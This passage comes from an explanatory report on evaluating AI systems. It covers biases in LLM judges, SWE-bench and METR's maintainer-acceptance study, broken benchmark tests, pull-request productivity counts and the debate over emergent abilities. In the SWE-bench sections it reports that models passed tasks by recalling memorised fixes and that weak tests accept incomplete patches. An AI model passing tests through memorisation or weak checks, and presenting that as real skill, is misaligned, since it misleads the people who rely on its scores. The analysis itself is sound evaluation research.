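Model judges and people can also apply the same criterion differently. Szymanski and colleagues asked dietitians, clinical psychologists and a GPT-4 judge to explain their choices between answers. GPT-4's explanations often equated clarity with detail, while the experts wanted short, well-organised answers that a client could follow. Model judges' bias toward longer answers has probably shrunk in general chat, but developers whose readers need brevity still have reason to test for it.

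### The judge's own family

Ansari and colleagues had eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

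If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the model's bias is 2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest. The bias persisted when the researchers left out the five criteria, and telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.094 places. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was about half as large.

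Stronger models have therefore not removed this bias. But the measure compares judges only with one another, so it can't show whether a model's own ranking or the other judges' rankings are closer to a doctor's. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it would rate highly, so it could favour its own work without recognising it as its own.

Awuni and colleagues found some evidence that judges favor answers from their own model family partly because that text is more predictable to them. Among the older open models they tested, answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. The same-family judge also assigned about twice the probability to each token (a word or part of a word). Accounting for this predictability reduced the same-family advantage by 61%.

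The same study shows that estimates of a judge's bias toward its own model family can mislead if they ignore answer quality. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others makes Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi look neutral. Most of that difference arose because Qwen wrote better answers and Yi worse ones. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers gives Qwen and Yi a bias of 7.6 points each.

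*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that frontier judges favor models from their own family. Its judges decided whether responses were acceptable, which may leave less room for this preference than ranking good answers does. However, Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which judges showed the preference even when applying yes-or-no criteria. The safest choice is a judge from a family with no system in the comparison.

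### Wrong answers the judge cannot check

A judge can catch a confident wrong answer only if it can work out or look up the right one. JudgeBench tests this with 350 items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness. Of these errors, this one shows the clearest improvement. In *Reliability without Validity*, kappa on the JudgeBench items ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B, released in 2024, to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026.

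Choosing a judge by how well it matches human preferences is risky. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

Progress is less evident in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be high if nearly all the altered concepts were wrong, so the formula could account for part of the drop, but a judge that misses errors researchers planted is still a poor safeguard against accidental ones.

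*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four frontier-model judges with clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions with missing information. Every judge accepted more answers as appropriate than the stricter of two independent clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47), so the stricter one isn't necessarily right. But all four judges erred mainly towards leniency, so taking their majority vote wouldn't correct that bias.

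### Separate criteria, similar scores

Developers often ask for separate scores on qualities such as coherence and fluency to find out what to fix. This works only if the scores can vary separately, and the coherence score from G-Eval, an older judge, showed little sign of doing so.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports mixed results for newer judges. The most common score from Gemma 3 and from Qwen 3.5 varied across criteria, as the experts' did, so neither model just repeated one grade. But on fluency, both agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the numbers the models compute internally. These classifiers recovered the experts' fluency ratings fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 to 0.60, so the models apparently encoded information about fluency that their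 scores didn't reflect.

People blur criteria too. In Narayanan's data, the average correlation between ratings on different criteria was 0.54 for crowdworkers and 0.44 for experts.

An overall agreement figure can hide a criterion on which the judge does badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The kappa between that vote and the clinicians' consensus was 0.74 overall, but 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help and 0.34 for embellishment. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a medical study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately. That seems right, particularly if the judge does badly on the criterion that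 matters most to the end user.

### Experts and lay readers

Since experts and lay readers often disagree, a judge can't match both. Three studies compared a judge with each group on the same outputs.

| Outputs and judge | Judge with experts | Judge with lay raters | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics advice, GPT-4 (Szymanski and colleagues) | 64% | 80% | 75% |
| Mental health advice, GPT-4 (Szymanski and colleagues) | 60% | 80% | 72% |
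| Endorsement in emotional support, Claude Sonnet 5 (Chi and colleagues) | κ = 0.65 | κ = 0.34 | κ = 0.40 |
| Endorsement in emotional support, Qwen3.8-Max (Chi and colleagues) | κ = 0.63 | κ = 0.40 | κ = 0.40 |
| News summaries, Qwen2.5-32B (Narayanan) | r = 0.55 | r = 0.04 | r = 0.76 |

Szymanski and colleagues had ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and a GPT-4 judge choose the better of two answers to 25 questions in each field. The judge agreed more with lay users than with the experts. It often overlooked harmful advice, such as a reply suggesting a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, which one psychologist called "harmful, bad". Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points, or one question in 25. The samples are small, and GPT-4 is an old model.

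*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. One measure was endorsement, which includes agreeing with the writer's account of who is to blame. Both model judges agreed more closely with two clinically trained annotators than with lay raters. The judges also agreed with the annotators' average more closely than the annotators agreed with each other, but an average is easier to match than one person's ratings.

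The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both annotators had marked. They also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement and fewer alternative views.

Better models may explain the difference between the two studies, but the instructions probably matter too. The table's agreement figures for the study by Szymanski and colleagues come from one general question about which answer was better overall. Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine specific behaviours, then asked whether each was present and how strongly. A judge with such instructions can apply an expert's standard without guessing it. But instructions alone don't explain the result, because the lay raters had a simplified version of the same rubric and still missed much of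 the endorsement.

On Narayanan's summaries, the largest judge agreed with the experts much more closely than the smallest did (0.55 against 0.13), but hardly any more closely with the crowdworkers, whose ratings depended mainly on the article and not on which system had summarised it. If the crowdworkers had been the intended readers, switching to the largest judge would hardly have helped the developer learn what they wanted.

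### An audited judge: ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), used a judge on a much larger scale. Its 809 metrics each describe a good or bad behaviour, such as helping users to reason for themselves or encouraging emotional dependence. Ten models each held conversations with a simulated user. GPT-5.6 Luna then read all 48,540 transcripts, decided whether the behaviour had occurred in each, and gave a short justification. The prompt left out whether the behaviour counted as good or bad.

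Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, so the judge's agreement with the experts was two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. This is a respectable result, and few benchmarks have as much published information about their judge.

The audit covered only 18 of the 809 metrics, however, and only four of those had several reviewers per conversation. Judging by the review totals, the other 14 apparently had one reviewer per conversation, so a majority verdict would not be meaningful for them. If the 83.3% comes from the four metrics alone, it represents 30 of 36 conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 92%. Pairs of experts agreed on those four metrics only 44% to 73% of the time.

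The agreement figure also can't show the direction of the judge's errors. If the judge reversed one verdict in six at random, a model with a true pass rate of 78% would score about 69%, and every gap between models would shrink by a third. The errors can't be that random, because all ten models had a pass rate of zero on one group of metrics. They might also favour particular models. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded its own conversations and came second on desirable behaviours, 0.2 points behind GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same model family, and 1.9 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. The results of Ansari and colleagues are a good reason to repeat the grading with a judge from another company.

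The judge's verdicts also sometimes vary between runs. When the researchers ran it three times on 240 conversations, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. Even a correct verdict is useful only if the conversation tests the right thing. The outside experts thought the examples tested the right thing in 20 of 33 assessments and were unsure in ten.

### When extra facts count as errors

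A judge can follow its instructions and still produce a misleading score. A practitioner's April 2025 blog post, *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge*, describes a system that scored only 55% for correctness on an automated metric, although users preferred it more than 70% of the time.

The team had modelled its metric on Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating systems that look up documents before answering. A metric of this type breaks the answer and an expert's reference into separate facts and counts the matches. Any fact in the answer that isn't in the reference is a false positive, even if it is true. With an F1 score,

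F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + extra facts + missing facts)

Suppose a customer asks about returning a coat, and the reference says that returns are possible within 30 days and that the customer needs the receipt. One answer gives both facts and adds that refunds take five days, return postage is free and sale items are excluded. All of this is true, but the F1 is 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57. Another answer mentions only the 30 days, so the customer could arrive at the shop without the receipt, but its F1 is higher, at 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67.

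The team switched to a metric that sorts answers by how they compare with the expert's: equivalent, consistent but less complete, consistent but with additional information, or in disagreement. Accuracy on this metric was 78%, which the post describes as much closer to what the user tests had suggested.

This account comes from one team and omits the number of questions and users. The closeness of 78% to 70% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a share of accurate answers and the other is a share of comparisons won. Users may like extra detail whether or not it is true, and the expert's answer can't confirm facts it doesn't contain, so someone still has to check the additions. The original fault is easy to believe, though, because it follows directly from the formula.

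### The case for judges

The alternative to a language model judge is often a few people who disagree with one another. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge, at 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge chose the same research report as an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58% of the time, but there were only ten pairs of reports.

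Results in law are mixed. *LEXam* (2025) tested a group of language model judges on 50 answers to law exam questions. For each of three legal experts, the group's scores were closer than the expert's to the average of the other two experts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models including Llama and Mixtral judged whether selected passages explained the outcome of a human rights case. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, on a sample of only 30 documents.

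Judges do best when the question is about something easy to see in the text. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used a panel of judges to decide whether a model had given in to a patient's demands in a simulated emergency consultation. The panel's kappa with two physicians was 0.94 to 0.96, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.94.

Some impressive agreement figures use a looser standard, counting scores within one point of each other as agreement. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that its panel of judges agreed with clinicians in this sense 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion, while clinicians agreed with each other 63% to 93% of the time. Such agreement is easy to reach if nearly every output gets a 4 or a 5, as happened in *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients. Physicians and judges agreed on the general level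 of quality, but each of the three judges' rank correlations with the physicians was below 0.3. A hospital could use such a judge to confirm that a system is generally acceptable, but not to choose between two good ones.

Anyone can also read a judge's rubric, dispute it and propose a better one, which is much of the appeal of rubrics written by experts. By contrast, nobody knows what standard Narayanan's crowdworkers applied. ImpactBench's reviewers recommended changing the name of the metric in 10 of 33 assessments. The team with the 55% score could trace the problem to a single rule about extra facts and replace it, which would have been much harder if the score had come from a trained metric or a crowd.

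## Automated tests of generated code

An evaluator can run computer code and see what it does, which isn't possible with summaries or medical advice. A test is a short program that calls a piece of code with a known input and checks the result. For example, a test might give a function the prices of two items, €2 and €3, and check that it returns a total of 5. The result doesn't depend on how the code is worded, so two programs that do the same thing in different ways usually both pass or both fail.

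### How a test suite scores a patch

The tasks in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes. Each task is based on a reported fault or a request for a feature (an "issue"). A programmer had written changes to resolve it and submitted them for review (a "pull request"), and a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, had merged them into the main code. The model gets the issue's text and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

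OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. A program applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets a point only if every test passes, so a patch that fails one test out of fifty scores the same as an empty one. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved, usually with one attempt per task, though pass@k and pass^k use several.

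Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on this set when they announced models. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%.

Tests check only behaviour that somebody thought to specify. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives the example of a patch that must leave certain extra fields out of a program's output. A functional test checks that the fields are gone, but a separate test is needed to check that programs written for the old format can still use the output. Many patches in the study passed the functional tests but broke requirements of this kind that human reviewers had raised.

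Other faults don't show up in the program's behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The screen looks the same either way, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

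### What maintainers would merge

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, March 2026) examines whether maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks.

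The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of them, and the other 31 seem to be failed patches that METR used for a separate check. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

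They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which had once been good enough to merge. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the reviews and corrects for it by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks therefore gets 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

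On average, the test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge about 42% of the patches that passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

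The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. The human patches may also have had an advantage, because they had already been reviewed once and the maintainers could have recognised some of them. If so, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large, though no plausible baseline would eliminate the gap.

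The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either unusually high standards in the project or an unusually strict maintainer.

### Why they said no

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. Some fixed the issue but broke other code. Others had a fault in their core function and did not properly solve the problem in the issue, even though they passed every test.

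The kinds of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had core faults. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches had only quality problems, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

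These reasons matter to different people. Users of the finished software will notice a core fault or a broken feature straight away. Poor style mostly slows down the maintainers, and it affects users only later, if it makes the next fault harder to find. A company that wants a throwaway script could reasonably ignore a rejection for style.

The maintainers' objections went beyond minor details. METR also asked them how close each patch was to being mergeable, and recounted the results with 80% of the way as the pass mark. About 85% of the human patches passed, so this standard is fairly lenient, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

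METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on whether its code passed the tests, and 8 minutes based on whether maintainers accepted it. These figures are less reliable than the gap in acceptance, because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to estimate time horizons precisely.

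METR notes that each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The results cover one benchmark and one agent setup (the software that lets a model read files and run commands).

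METR's 2025 predecessor to the maintainer study looked for additional faults, including missing documentation and inadequate tests. Human solutions to its tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. The gap on small repairs may therefore not predict the gap on a large new feature.

### The trend, and newer models

Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). This is weak evidence, as METR says. When the researchers left out GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

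Acceptance could also have risen more slowly than the pass rate because a constant share of passing patches was accepted. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and the newest, about 15 months later, on 63, a rise of about 28 percentage points a year. If the adjusted acceptance rate had stayed at 58% of the pass rate, it would have risen by only about 16 points a year, and the gap between the two rates would have widened by about 12 points a year. The slower rise in acceptance therefore doesn't mean that passing patches were getting worse.

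In an online debate about these results, one reader argued that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The reader predicted each model's acceptance rate from the other four, using a rising line, a single step up and a flat line. The flat line had the smallest mean squared error, at 0.0100, against 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line. These correspond to typical errors of 10, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so all three predicted about equally badly, and five models are too few to choose between them. Other readers objected that the sample mixed flagship models with cheaper ones and ended just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers had found clearly better.

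Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives strong evidence that models' capabilities are still improving, but it doesn't cover what code maintainers accept.

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warning-message task, comes closest to a follow-up. Its maker, Cognition, also sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They decided which faults would block a merge, such as a failed test or changes to unrelated files. A patch with a blocking fault scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests and scripts check some criteria, and an LLM judge checks others, including readability. A program also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they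 should fail, since a test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the highest score, 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. No maintainer reads the individual patches, and the score gives partial credit for quality, so these percentages aren't merge rates. They can't be compared with METR's 33% either, because the tasks are deliberately harder. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. The model SWE-2, for example, came third of eight on the previous version of the benchmark and sixth on this one.

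### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also fail a patch that works. SWE-bench takes its tests from the original pull requests, where programmers wrote them to check one particular solution, so a different solution can be just as good and still fail.

OpenAI looked for such cases among the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

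In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details the issue never mentioned. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of code read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In 26 other tasks, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the issue didn't describe. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The model's instructions describe only one fault, but the tests cover all three.

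These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

Models solved some of the faulty tasks, but not always by skill. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points of its benchmark score. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning shows that it got the parameter from training data on a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. The projects are public, so their code had ended up in the models' training data. Models wouldn't have this advantage on a company's private code, so the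 benchmark score overstates how well they would do there.

OpenAI's audit also matters for METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one. The two findings are compatible, since a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad. But the sample was small, and METR didn't choose it at random. If maintainers would have accepted one in ten of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

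In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. It later also audited SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

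Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers named weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the researchers did so in 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, solving every sound task would give a model only 72.6%, so at least a few of the passes must have come from broken tasks. OpenAI has an interest in blaming benchmarks for its models' failures, but anyone can look up the SWE-bench Verified examples, and weak tests raise its models' scores.

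Benchmark makers normally check that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests can meet both conditions and still accept wrong patches or reject right ones. Its benchmark therefore also runs each set of tests on many other patches, drawn from 82,579 written by coding agents. FrontierCode handles the problem of names by having a language model adapt the tests to the names in each patch. This should help with cases like `get_annotation`, though the model adapting the tests can also make mistakes.

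### Counting pull requests

A company that has bought a coding tool can also measure what its programmers produce. The usual counts are easy to collect because the software that stores the code records them automatically.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

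To estimate how much of the increase in developers' output came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a rise of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it.

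He and colleagues found no sign that developers who had to meet such a target split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one didn't rise.

A flat revert rate is some evidence against sudden disasters but shows little else. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and people were checking less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the revert rate, because each month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier, when there were fewer. Developers also fix many faults without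 reverting anything. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis, but nobody knows how many of those bugs were old and how many came from the new AI-written code.

Two studies of public projects suggest that a maintainer's approval, the standard that METR used to check automated tests, is also a proxy. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a later pull request had to fix the work were 1.62 times as high for the agents, though in most cases the same agent wrote the fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes by agents that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for an improvement, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down.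 Of the 28 that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code.

Merged work may also be a poor way to compare models. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, but the comparison is imprecise because few developers were still working without AI. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, summarises a November 2026 paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. An export order forced users of Claude Fable 5 back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, for about two and a half weeks that summer, and their merge rates barely changed. A count of merged pull requests can't show whether this was because the stronger model was little help with their daily work or because reviewers were already the limit on how much could be merged.

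Counting merged changes treats a corrected spelling mistake and a new payment system as equal. Epoch AI, a research group, instead had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes in OpenAI's Codex project. These estimates measure how much work the developers did better than a count does, but they don't measure whether anyone wants the resulting features.

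### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed developers' work further, through to the release of software to the public. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

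| Count | With AI tools | What a rise means |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | There is more code to maintain |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | Developers and agents are more active |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Reviewers get more proposed changes |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Developers spread their work more widely |
| Releases | 1.3 times | Users can get new versions more often |

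Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the standard formula for one stage is

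output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Raising code to 2.8 while review stays at 1 raises output to only 1.24, and no amount of code would raise it above 1.26.

Of the counts in the table, releases are the closest to what users receive, but a release may contain a feature that thousands had requested or a fix for a bug introduced the week before. The researchers therefore also studied new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps grew overall, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

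The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. Ratings and downloads are also a rough measure of value. They leave out software that companies build for their own staff. An existing app that crashes less often may also be much better for its users without gaining downloads.

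## Thresholds, repeated attempts and averages

A patch that passes 49 of its 50 tests gets no credit on SWE-bench. If each test earned credit, it would score 98%. The two scores would lead readers to opposite conclusions about the same model and code.

### All or nothing

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, the model scores 90%. If only complete success counts, it scores 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% adds five points to the partial-credit score but raises the rate of complete success from 35% to 60%.

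Partial credit suits a user who will check and finish the work, such as a translator editing a draft, because every correct sentence saves some effort. It makes more sense to count only complete successes when the user can't use an unfinished result. For example, if an agent cancels a traveller's old ticket and then fails to book the new one, the traveller is worse off than before.

A developer can't work out either score from the other without also knowing how the errors are spread across tasks. At 90% step accuracy, ten tasks of ten steps contain ten errors in total. No task succeeds if each has one error, but nine succeed if all ten errors fall in the same task.

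### Sudden jumps in ability

This arithmetic is behind a long dispute about how language models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero or near chance as models grew, then rose steeply. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

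In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

The table applies this to a five-digit answer, treating each digit as one token.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
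|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls evenly, but the share of correct answers barely increases at first and then rises sharply. A model in the top row would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions, the same as a model with no ability. The formula assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false for real models.

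They tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When scored by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

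They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed there appeared under just two metrics. One was exact match, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes this grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between that probability and 1, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. When they switched to the Brier score for LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

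Finally, the researchers produced a jump on purpose. In a set of small networks, the ability to reproduce pictures improved steadily with network size. When the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a cut-off they had chosen, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Users often do need the whole answer. Someone paying an invoice gets no benefit from an amount with four correct digits out of five. For that person, the model goes from useless to useful over a short range of sizes, even if nothing inside it changed suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible. Their result matters most for forecasting. A developer who wants to predict whether the next model will manage a task should track a smooth measure or use a very large test. A user deciding whether to rely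 on today's model should look at complete answers.

Later research suggests that the metric doesn't explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who related abilities to pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found a tipping point that remained under continuous metrics. The paper also cites Lu and colleagues (2024), who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps on several continuous measures, including word length, though none of them measures performance on a task that a user would set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.

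### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

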